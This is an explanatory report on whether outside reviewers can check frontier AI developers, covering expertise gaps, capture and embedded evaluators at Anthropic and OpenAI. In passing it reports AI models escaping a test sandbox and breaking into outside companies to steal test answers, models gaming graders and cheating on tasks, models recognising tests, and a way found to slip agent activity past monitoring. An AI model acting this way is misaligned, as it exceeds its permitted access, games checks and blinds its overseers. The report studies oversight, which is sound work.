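# Expertise gaps and capture risk for outside reviewers of frontier AI

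## Who reviews frontier AI developers, and what expertise gaps and capture are

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. They test their own models for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, and they decide for themselves whether the results allow a release. Since about 2023, a small set of outside reviewers has emerged to assess developers' models or safety practices: government institutes, nonprofit evaluators, audit firms and expert panels. Their work matters most when they disagree with the developer. A reviewer overrules a developer when they disagree on a safety decision and the reviewer's conclusion prevails. For example, the company might delay a launch or add a safeguard it had thought unnecessary.

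Whether outsiders can effectively review a frontier AI developer depends partly on their competence, since the people who build a model usually know it better than outsiders do. It also depends on their independence, since reviewers may need the company's goodwill, money or documents.

### The reviewers

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is the reviewer that appears most often. It became known for estimating "time horizons", the length of the tasks a model can finish with a given reliability, measured by how long a skilled person needs for them. Its listed work now also includes tracking recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build better AI), evaluating the systems that monitor AI agents, writing risk assessments and investigating incidents. Apollo Research, which started in London in 2023, focuses more narrowly on detecting deception, such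 as a model hiding its aims or deliberately doing badly on a test.

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It tests models by agreement with their developers, often before release, to see how much the models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It also publishes research.

Its American counterpart has changed its name twice. According to The Next Web, the Biden administration set it up in 2023, also as an AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration then renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its focus to standards and national security. In September 2026 Trump ordered the government to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence". By October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) called the centre the Center for Advancing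 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST, the federal standards agency, says the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by the spring, including some of models that the public has never seen. Developers frequently hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can see what a model would do without them. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had since stopped publishing its research.

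Audit firms are newer to this work, and their role is less settled. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that the contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI complained that many existing evaluations measure performance but not, for example, how often a model writes insecure software. At Ernst & Young, Smith, Link and colleagues (2026) advise company boards on overseeing AI more actively in *What boards need to know about the White House Accord*, a more limited role than examining a model.

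In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define the job more fully, as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information. They grade audits on four levels of assurance, ranging from lower levels, where the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, to the top level, where the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. In January 2026, they put the best existing practice at level one and judged levels three and four not yet feasible.

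All these bodies mostly produce advice, often in a published report, and none can stop a release on its own authority. NIST describes the American testing agreements as a means of "driving voluntary product improvements". The federal framework for vetting models before release, which grew out of an executive order in early June 2026, is also voluntary. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reports that officials would not say what the framework contains or who had seen it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) found no plans to publish it.

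The European Union's AI Act, as passed in 2024, lets the European Commission order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, with enforcement due to begin in August 2026. None of the reviewers above has that power, so they have to persuade the developer's managers, its board, a government or the public to act.

### From short tests to staff inside the company

For most of the period since 2023, outside review meant a short test of a finished model. The developer gave a reviewer access shortly before launch, the reviewer ran its tasks, and a summary appeared with the release. METR's 2025 review of a pilot risk report from Anthropic went further. A risk report is a developer's written argument about how dangerous its models are and why its safeguards suffice. For its review, METR drew on internal documents, written answers to its questions, interviews with key employees,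 and its own earlier measurements.

Government testing widened in the spring of 2026, when the US centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These were still agreements to test models, but Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described them as a sharp change for an administration that had put speed first.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a combination of its models, one public and another still in testing, had escaped a closed test environment. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) recount in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that the models exploited an unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside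 companies months earlier, without anyone noticing at the time, after a contractor mistakenly connected a test environment to the internet.

Freedman and Hadfield conclude that the public knows of these failures only because the companies chose to disclose them. That holds better for Anthropic's case than for OpenAI's, since Hugging Face's own security team had also spotted suspicious activity. But the incidents did expose a limit of pre-release testing, because the harm came during development and testing, before a reviewer of finished products would normally start work.

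Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, discussed the incident in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he proposed that every frontier company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to embedded evaluators, meaning outside reviewers who work inside the developer for weeks or longer. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the completed model. He cited as precedent the bank supervisors who sometimes sit among a bank's employees. He committed Anthropic to giving this access without waiting for rivals, and reported in November that the work had begun (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

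The White House endorsed part of the idea on September 29, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. The one-page text describes four layers of checks on the companies, among them review by outside evaluators and independent oversight at board level. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, read it as official endorsement of self-regulation, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, also described it as voluntary. A signatory that didn't work closely with its evaluators would therefore be breaking a promise, with no legal violation.

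### Audit laws and bills

Illinois has gone furthest, by requiring large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The requirement is part of SB 315, which became law in July 2026 and takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), describes it as the first state law to require such audits.

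In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would license Independent Verification Organizations, bodies of technical experts who would judge whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. Freedman and Hadfield, who support the bill, described it in August as a bipartisan proposal. The Great American AI Act was still a bipartisan draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan when Khan (2026) mentioned it in June in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. A week later, the House Science Committee advanced an Obernolte bill to give the US testing centre a basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

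Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the Great American AI Act was close to passing in the autumn. In September, Curi found a general consensus that Washington would not act soon. In November, Amodei was still offering an "early outline" of what a federal law might contain, including testing, auditing and embedded evaluators.

### Lack of skill, lack of information, lack of will

An expertise gap is a difference in skill and experience between the reviewer's staff and the developer's. People often confuse it with other reasons a review can go wrong. Suppose a developer hands over the complete record of a training run in which the model learned to fool the program that graded its answers. An engineer who has trained such models might see the problem in an afternoon, but a reviewer without that experience might mistake the rising scores for progress. More documents would not help the reviewer, because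 the developer has hidden nothing.

The size of the expertise gap is disputed. Freedman and Hadfield write that most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies. In the same article, they write that technical talent is not what is missing, because METR, Apollo Research, cybersecurity firms and the big audit firms already have much of what the work requires. Both statements could be true if the outside experts are skilled but few.

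Anthropic's break-ins illustrate a different problem, an information gap, which is a difference in what the two sides have seen. Recognising an intrusion in a computer log is ordinary work for a security analyst, and plenty of people outside the company could presumably have done it if they had had the logs. An information gap can hinder a brilliant reviewer as badly as a mediocre one.

Even when a reviewer closes that gap, it remains for everyone else. METR had a high level of access when it examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could speed up other developers. That may well be right, but the redactions still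 weaken a reviewer whose only power is to persuade. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence allowed several plausible readings and that Anthropic's own researchers were also significantly uncertain about it. On such a question, the developer's staff may understand little more than the reviewer does, but the reviewer still lacks firm grounds for overruling them.

Capture occurs when a reviewer comes to serve the interests of the firm it reviews, through money, career prospects, dependence on the firm's information or a shared outlook. For example, an evaluator who has the skill and the documents might find that a safeguard fails one time in five, but write that there is "room for improvement" because the company will decide next month whether to renew the evaluator's contract.

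When a published report agrees with the company, readers can rarely tell whether the reviewer missed a problem, never saw it, played it down, or looked hard and found that the company was right. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information seldom shows whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of reviews that use non-public material. Lack of expertise, lack of access and capture also need different remedies, and a remedy for one can worsen another. Hiring people from the developers adds expertise but also brings in old loyalties. Reviewers who work inside the company get more information, but they may also become loyal to their new colleagues.

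### Kinds of capture

The economist George Stigler gave the idea its best-known form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit", rejecting the view that governments regulate to protect the public. The state can do things that no firm can alone, such as keeping newcomers out of a market, and firms offer votes and money in return. They tend to win because each has a great deal at stake, while the cost is spread across millions of people who would spend more on studying the rule than they would save by defeating it. One of his tests used American states' truck weight limits from the early 1930s. The limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, and where railways mostly hauled over long distances and so had less to fear from trucks.

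Critics who accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, a charge that Amodei acknowledges, usually mean roughly that a leading firm is asking for rules its smaller rivals will struggle to meet. Stigler's theory fits a nonprofit evaluator only loosely, because an evaluator has no subsidies or market protection to hand out. The element of exchange still applies, since a developer can offer a reviewer access, contracts and jobs in return for a clean report.

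Wendy Wagner, a law professor, described a route to capture that requires no exchange between firms and regulators. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010) examines how American agencies write rules. An agency has to take the comments it receives seriously, since a court may strike down a rule that ignores an important one, but hardly anything obliges commenters to be brief. Well-funded firms can therefore submit more technical material than the agency's staff can work through. Public-interest groups with less money fall behind or drop out, and the agency ends up arguing on the industry's terms. Wagner argues that firms can benefit from providing too much information as well as too little. An embedded evaluator with full access to a company's internal documents could face the same difficulty, and might have to ask the company's staff which files matter.

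In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), James Kwak, another legal scholar, tried to explain why American financial regulators before the 2008 crisis had so often shared the banks' view of what was safe. He thought money and the hope of a later job in banking were only part of the answer. He argued that regulators also lean towards the positions of people they see as their own kind, people whose status they look up to, and people they know socially. A regulator influenced this way can sincerely believe that the industry's position serves the public. That makes cultural capture hard to prove, because from outside it looks much the same as being honestly persuaded by a good argument.

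Some current complaints about AI evaluators are of the kind Kwak describes. METR has said that it takes no funding from frontier developers, so its critics point to relationships instead. Curi reports objections to the ties METR's people have with the companies they would police and with effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible, in which there is strong concern about AI risk. AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the developers are well suited to judge what a model can do. That is a fair defence of the reviewers' skill, but it doesn't address Kwak's worry about shared identity.

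## The view that outsiders know too little to overrule a developer

A reviewer with no ties to a developer can still be wrong about its models. On one view, the reviewer's error is the most likely explanation for any disagreement between them, because the developer's staff built the model and the reviewer has had only a few weeks with it. Letting the reviewer overrule the developer would then usually replace a better-informed judgement with a less informed one.

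### What the people who trained the model know

Developers know how they trained a model, which helps them explain odd behaviour. When ChatGPT developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins, OpenAI traced it to a reward signal, a score that training uses to reinforce some answers over others. The signal had accidentally favoured creature metaphors in an optional "Nerdy" personality. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, and that further training spread the habit to the model's other modes. Any user could have noticed the goblins, but finding the cause required access to the reward signals and knowledge of what had changed between versions.

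Developers also know how to draw out everything a model can do, which evaluators call elicitation. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can learn unfamiliar, game-like tasks by trying things out. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the official setup. That setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and cut off the start of long histories, but OpenAI had trained the model to keep its reasoning and summarise histories that grew too long. Restoring those two features tripled the score, according to OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*. The gap persisted with the next model, GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

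It makes sense to give every model the same plain setup in a puzzle test, because that makes the scores comparable. But a safety reviewer who did the same could badly understate what a model would do for someone who configured it properly.

The developer's staff have also seen the tests that went wrong. If a model does surprisingly badly on a hacking test, an engineer may remember that a tool in the test environment was broken that week, while a reviewer who receives only the final score might find it reassuring. Nobody writes all of this knowledge down, and much of it goes out of date when the next model arrives.

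Outside reviewers can question a developer, but they need to know what to ask. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, describes this difficulty in *Total research transparency would be nice*. When METR was preparing a report on the risk of losing control of AI at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, it had to show in advance how each question related to that risk. It could not make open-ended requests such as "describe your training process in detail", which might have revealed problems nobody had thought of. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

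The companies could have answered broader questions, so this part of their advantage is an information gap they chose to keep, separate from any gap in expertise.

### The developers' position and the 2024 exchange

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, makes a moderate version of the argument in *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025). It describes outside assessment as a complement to a company's internal safety work, not a replacement for it, partly because internal teams have "deep knowledge of their systems and development processes". Outsiders can check the company's own assessments, test the model by other methods, or provide skills and staff that the company lacks. In each role, they inform a decision that the developer still makes.

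The same document says that experts with both skill in elicitation and deep knowledge of a field such as biology are still scarce. It also recommends giving assessors only the information they need, and protecting training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). This is reasonable, since a leak could help rivals or criminals, but it means that developers are citing their superior knowledge while advising one another to share as little of it as they can.

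In 2024, people at Anthropic and METR argued about whether skill or access was the real obstacle to outside auditing. Anthropic had just revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its public rules for when a more capable model needs stronger safeguards. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a critic objected that the chief executive and one other officer would largely decide whether the company had done enough, and suggested strong outside auditing. An Anthropic employee replied that no outside body could currently do such an audit. The employee wrote that it felt "like a fabricated option rather than lack of ambition", meaning an option that looks available but can't be taken in practice.

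The critic answered that METR had lacked the access to do a proper evaluation, and that Anthropic could provide that access. In its own reply, METR partly agreed with Anthropic, saying it was short of capacity and couldn't promise thorough evaluations for all the top companies at short notice. But it called the companies' willingness to share access and information "a bigger bottleneck than METR's capacity or expertise". It said this was especially true of lighter work, such as reviewing a company's testing plans or having a METR employee observe its processes.

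Both sides had something to gain from their answers, since the Anthropic employee had a policy to defend and METR wanted better access. Later events fit METR's account somewhat better. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted risk report for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), and METR criticised its evidence and reasoning in some detail. But METR had also had well over a year to build its skills, so this doesn't prove whether access or skill had been the tighter limit.

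Anthropic's 2026 policy requires outside review of a risk report in some circumstances. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the model must be "highly capable", a very high bar, and Anthropic must judge that it has significantly redacted the report.

### Formal and real authority

Even if a law gave a reviewer the right to make the final decision, the reviewer might have little control over it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why by distinguishing formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. Shareholders formally control a company's board, for example, but the board may in practice follow the executives it is supposed to supervise.

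In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss has formal authority and a subordinate proposes projects. Here the boss stands for the reviewer and the subordinate for the developer.

1. Several possible projects look identical at the start. Some are bad enough that choosing blindly would be worse than doing nothing.
2. Both people investigate. The boss learns what every project is worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e.
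3. A subordinate who has learned the answer recommends the project he likes best, which may not be the one that is best for the boss.
4. If the boss is informed, she picks her own favourite, whatever the subordinate recommended.
5. If she is not, she approves his recommendation. His interests overlap with hers enough that his favourite is worth something to her, and an alternative picked in ignorance could be much worse.

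The subordinate gets his way when he is informed and the boss is not. The probability of this is (1 − E) × e, where E is the boss's chance of being informed and e is the subordinate's. If a reviewer is informed 20% of the time and the developer 90%, the developer decides (1 − 0.2) × 0.9 = 72% of cases, even though the reviewer holds all the formal power. The reviewer decides 20%, and in the remaining 8% neither side knows enough, so nothing goes ahead.

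These percentages are made up, and nobody has measured the real ones. The calculation also assumes that the two sides learn independently. If the reviewer learned only things the developer already knew, the developer's share would be 70%, which is hardly different. Improving the reviewer's knowledge would change the result much more. A reviewer informed half the time would cut the developer's share to 45%.

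Overruling would be rarer than the reviewer's 20% suggests, because both sides must be informed and disagree. Both are informed in 18% of cases. If they agreed in two-thirds of those, the reviewer would overrule the developer in 6% of all cases.

The boss in this model defers because that is her best choice given what she knows, not because she is lazy or corrupt, so a completely independent reviewer would defer too. Aghion and Tirole add that the subordinate gains more real authority when the boss has too many decisions to oversee or too little time for each. A reviewer who covers several developers and has a few days before a launch has both problems.

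Formal power can even reduce what a reviewer learns. In the model, a subordinate whose interests differ sharply from his boss's will share less with her if she can overrule him, because a better-informed boss is more likely to overrule. If a developer were informed 90% of the time, it would volunteer helpful information only if it valued the reviewer's preferred outcome more than 90% as much as its own. The model assumes that no contract can force the subordinate to share what he knows, so a well-enforced disclosure law could change this result.

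The 72% also assumes that the uninformed boss approves the proposal because she would rather have the subordinate's favourite than nothing. That assumption fits safety decisions less well. Aghion and Tirole note that if one of the options would do her real harm, she can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate has ruled that option out, provided she can check the evidence. A reviewer worried about catastrophe could similarly withhold approval until the developer had shown the model was safe. The reviewer might not need to know as much as the developer, but would need evidence capable of showing that the model was safe.

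### A science too young for either side

For some of the gravest risks, such evidence may not exist yet. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) raises this doubt about loss-of-control risk, the danger that AI systems will undermine or escape human control. She thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful models might try to take control. Companies publish results from tests of whether a model behaves as intended, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the model to do well on those tests. Many of the companies' safety claims are also too imprecise to prove or disprove.

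Cotra wants outside reviewers to act more like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk and finding ways to test them. They should also publish as much of the evidence as possible, so that other researchers can reach their own conclusions and judge how good the reviewers are.

Her doubt applies to developers as much as to reviewers. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company and become harder to interpret as models improve. He admits that OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of how behaviour learned in training will carry over to new situations, and thinks one is unlikely to arrive soon without help from more powerful AI. One of the company's main safety checks is to read the reasoning a model writes out while it works, and he says this is becoming less reliable. Pachocki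 has little obvious reason to exaggerate these problems, since they weaken his own company's authority to declare a model safe. He also says that outside auditors could help enforce mandatory safety standards.

Developers' handling of more ordinary problems gives them further reason to be modest about their expertise. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company had already begun training GPT-5.5 when it found the source of its models' habit of mentioning goblins, so the new model had the habit too. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests for dangerous abilities had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. An Anthropic employee replied in the LessWrong discussion that the models were far enough below the danger thresholds that the omission mattered little. That may be so,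 but the techniques were well known, and a competent outsider could have pointed out that they were missing.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the developer's 72% share came from being informed 90% of the time. Suppose that on a question about loss of control the developer is informed only 30% of the time, and the reviewer still 20%. The developer then decides 24% of cases because it knows the answer and the reviewer doesn't, and in 56% neither side knows. Aghion and Tirole assume that a subordinate who doesn't know the answer will admit it and recommend doing nothing. A developer racing its rivals might recommend a release anyway, and a reviewer would have no reason to defer to it.

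The developer still knows far more facts about its model than outsiders do, but it has no better method than anyone else for confidently concluding from those facts that the model will stay under control.

### What outsiders may know better

Reviewers who work with several developers can compare them. Cotra writes that legal and social obstacles make it hard for rival companies to share detailed information privately, so they learn about one another's methods mainly from published papers and reports. These usually leave out practical details. A reviewer who has seen how four companies monitor their AI agents might recognise a weakness at one of them because the other three had fixed it. Confidentiality agreements may stop the reviewer from explaining the comparison, but the reviewer can still use it to decide what to investigate.

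Some questions require knowledge that AI companies don't specialise in. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that biosecurity specialists may notice dangers that AI researchers miss, and that people with experience of attacking computer systems can judge whether a model's hacking skills would work outside a test. In classified areas, the developer may lack the necessary data. Without knowing how a company trained its model, a biologist can still see that the model's instructions for growing a pathogen would work.

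Outside scientists would also profit much less than company employees from moving faster, Cotra points out, but would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else. An insider who knows that a test was weak may still want to launch on schedule, so knowing more doesn't necessarily lead to a better decision.

There is some evidence that outsiders can find things insiders have missed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

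Few reviewers have all these strengths. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that a shortage of specialised expertise and computing resources leaves rigorous outside evaluation to a handful of organisations. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors fill gaps in their expertise by subcontracting or forming consortia. Cotra thinks the best-qualified outsiders may be researchers at competing AI companies. If she is right, much of the expertise is spread across the industry, and a developer can't claim that it alone can understand its model.

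### Diagnosing causes and checking procedures

The developer's advantage is greatest in explaining why a model behaves as it does. A reviewer might see that a model cheats on programming tasks and reasonably object to releasing it. But if the developer attributes the cheating to a faulty reward signal and the reviewer blames a deeper problem, the reviewer will usually have less evidence. Testing the rival explanations may require retraining parts of the model, and interpreting the results takes experience with earlier training runs.

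Checking whether a company followed its own procedures is often much easier. An early version of Anthropic's policy required the company to test its models for dangerous abilities every three months, and a participant in the 2024 discussion mentioned that it had once been three days late. Anyone with the two dates could have confirmed that. The revised policy called for a full assessment after six months of accumulated improvements, or once "effective compute" had grown fourfold. Effective compute includes efficiency gains as well as raw computing power, and the critic pointed out that it has to be inferred, imprecisely, from test results. An auditor would therefore need real expertise to check the compute, though not to check the dates.

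This distinction matters for the Illinois law, whose annual audit will examine a developer's compliance, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The trade association NetChoice opposed the bill, warning in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) that companies would have to hire "non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits against non-existent standards". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* calls this argument weak and notes that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill. Their endorsement suggests that two of the companies most likely to face these audits thought them possible.

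NetChoice had a stronger argument when it objected to the bill's vague wording. The bill banned releases that posed an "unreasonable" catastrophic risk, without defining what level of risk was unreasonable. An auditor can confirm that a company ran the tests it had promised and told the right people about the results, but would face all the scientific uncertainty that Cotra describes when deciding whether the remaining risk is reasonable.

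Developers' promises often combine both kinds of question. Many developers say they avoid putting "too much training pressure" on a model's written reasoning, because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks might learn to hide what it is doing. Cotra notes that several have trained on that reasoning by accident. An auditor with the training records and a capable engineer could find out whether this had happened, but neither the auditor nor the developer could yet say with any confidence how much training pressure is too much.

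## The view that deep access can close the gap

Much of the developers' advantage comes from having seen training records, failed tests and incident logs, and from hearing colleagues explain them. Supporters of deep access think outsiders could gain a good deal of this knowledge by working inside the company with the same systems and documents.

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to "close the gap" between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. It says it can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of the material is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. Instead, it will show that material to evaluators, who will publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

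Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) focuses mainly on when testing happens. Reviewers who test only the final checkpoint, the last copy of a model saved before its release, can miss earlier dangers. A misaligned model, one with aims its developers did not intend, could do harm inside the company long before release, perhaps by corrupting its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model.

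Apollo also worries that models can recognise tests. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 model remarked on being tested in 2% of cases at the start of one stage of training and in over 20% later on. A reviewer who saw only the finished model would not know that the figure had risen or why.

Access narrows the information gap directly. It may also narrow the expertise gap, though more slowly, because a reviewer who has watched several training runs learns what a normal one looks like. The information gap can narrow quickly. When METR tested Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026, the company was tracking only the AI agent activity that its software labelled as coming from Claude Code, its programming tool. METR's employee found that changing one setting altered the label and removed the activity from monitoring. Charnock and colleagues report that METR called this "highly non-obvious"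 to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15, 2026. Six METR employees received company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Amodei had said embedded evaluators would have permissions comparable to those of the company's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

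METR staff were already working at Anthropic before the announcement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an eleven-week assessment that began on August 12 and took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. METR staff interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on test results, computing power, headcount and AI use.

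OpenAI announced its own programme on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The programme assigns a different subject to each of four organisations: METR, Apollo, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

| Reviewer and host | Subject | Material open to the reviewer | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models and practices | Internal tools and information, with employee-like access | METR publishes its assessments; Anthropic can redact but not veto |
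| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems, approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study of monitoring, agreed in outline | Samples of checkpoints, training and test records, monitoring records | METR publishes; OpenAI can redact confidential material |
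| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts | One report, with no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings published |

(Reinforcement learning is the part of training that rewards some answers over others.)

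The two companies differ most in how long the reviewers stay. METR's access at Anthropic has no announced end date. At OpenAI, Apollo will have a team of six for four months, and Transluce will have six weeks from early December. Transluce and OpenAI intend a fuller assessment in early 2027, but have not settled the details.

Neither company can simply suppress a report it dislikes. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that Anthropic has no veto over METR's publications. Anthropic had more control over a review that METR published five days after the announcement, under terms agreed earlier. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, explain that Anthropic could have blocked that review or redacted any part of it, though it did neither. They had worked from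 the risk report alone and expected different terms in future.

Anthropic still has considerable power over what readers see. METR states in its November assessment that the company had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right, and whether its own findings depended significantly on the missing material. OpenAI can also redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may request the removal of evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because the conclusion is unfavourable.

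Transluce faces the strictest publication rule. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's staff will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may publish results only about released models. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee may well have more power to act on them than the public does, but the public will not see the findings on internal-only models, which embedded evaluators are especially well placed to examine.

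No law requires either company to host these reviewers. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no, partly because Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR has. Revoking it would be embarrassing after such a public commitment, which gives METR some protection. OpenAI would not need to revoke anything, because it could let the fixed-term pilots expire.

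### The dispute over OpenAI's terms

On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the critic Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the November terms break that promise, though he welcomes the programme, praises the choice of reviewers and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to do it. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge, which Mowshowitz takes as a sign of retreat. He hopes the pilots will lead to the access Altman described.

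The evaluators' own descriptions support him. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and also approves each staff member Transluce sends. Transluce will at least publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches an Apollo evaluator, the evaluator must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In her view, employees are the people who tell reviewers what they have missed.

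OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Evaluators can ask to speak to people outside the approved list and can use a formal process to confirm what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said the evaluators were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also says it gives each reviewer what their assessment needs.

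Deep access to a few things is still useful. Within the training run it is examining, METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, which is far more freedom than a reviewer gets with a finished model and a deadline. But OpenAI chose the run. An employee with ordinary access might overhear that a different, smaller run had gone badly wrong, whereas under its terms, METR has no obvious way to find out. The access OpenAI provides may be adequate for answering the questions in the agreements, but it isn't what Altman promised, and it will reveal fewer of the problems that the agreements didn't anticipate.

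### Proposed rules for embedded evaluators

Both sides in that dispute can point to the lack of a common standard. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) notes that nobody has settled what embedded evaluators should see, how they should report or who should pay them.

The most detailed proposal comes from Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. They break the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions and recommend an answer to each:

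1. **What should evaluators examine?** At a minimum, the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the restrictions on those agents, and whether models behave as intended throughout training and use.
2. **How should they gather information?** By combining direct tests of the company's systems, conversations with staff and internal documents, so that each can expose errors in the others.
3. **How long should they stay?** Continuously, where evaluators have the capacity.
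4. **When should they investigate?** All the time, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes.
5. **What terms should protect them?** Rights of access, rules on handling secrets, safeguards for independence and legal protection, all agreed beforehand.
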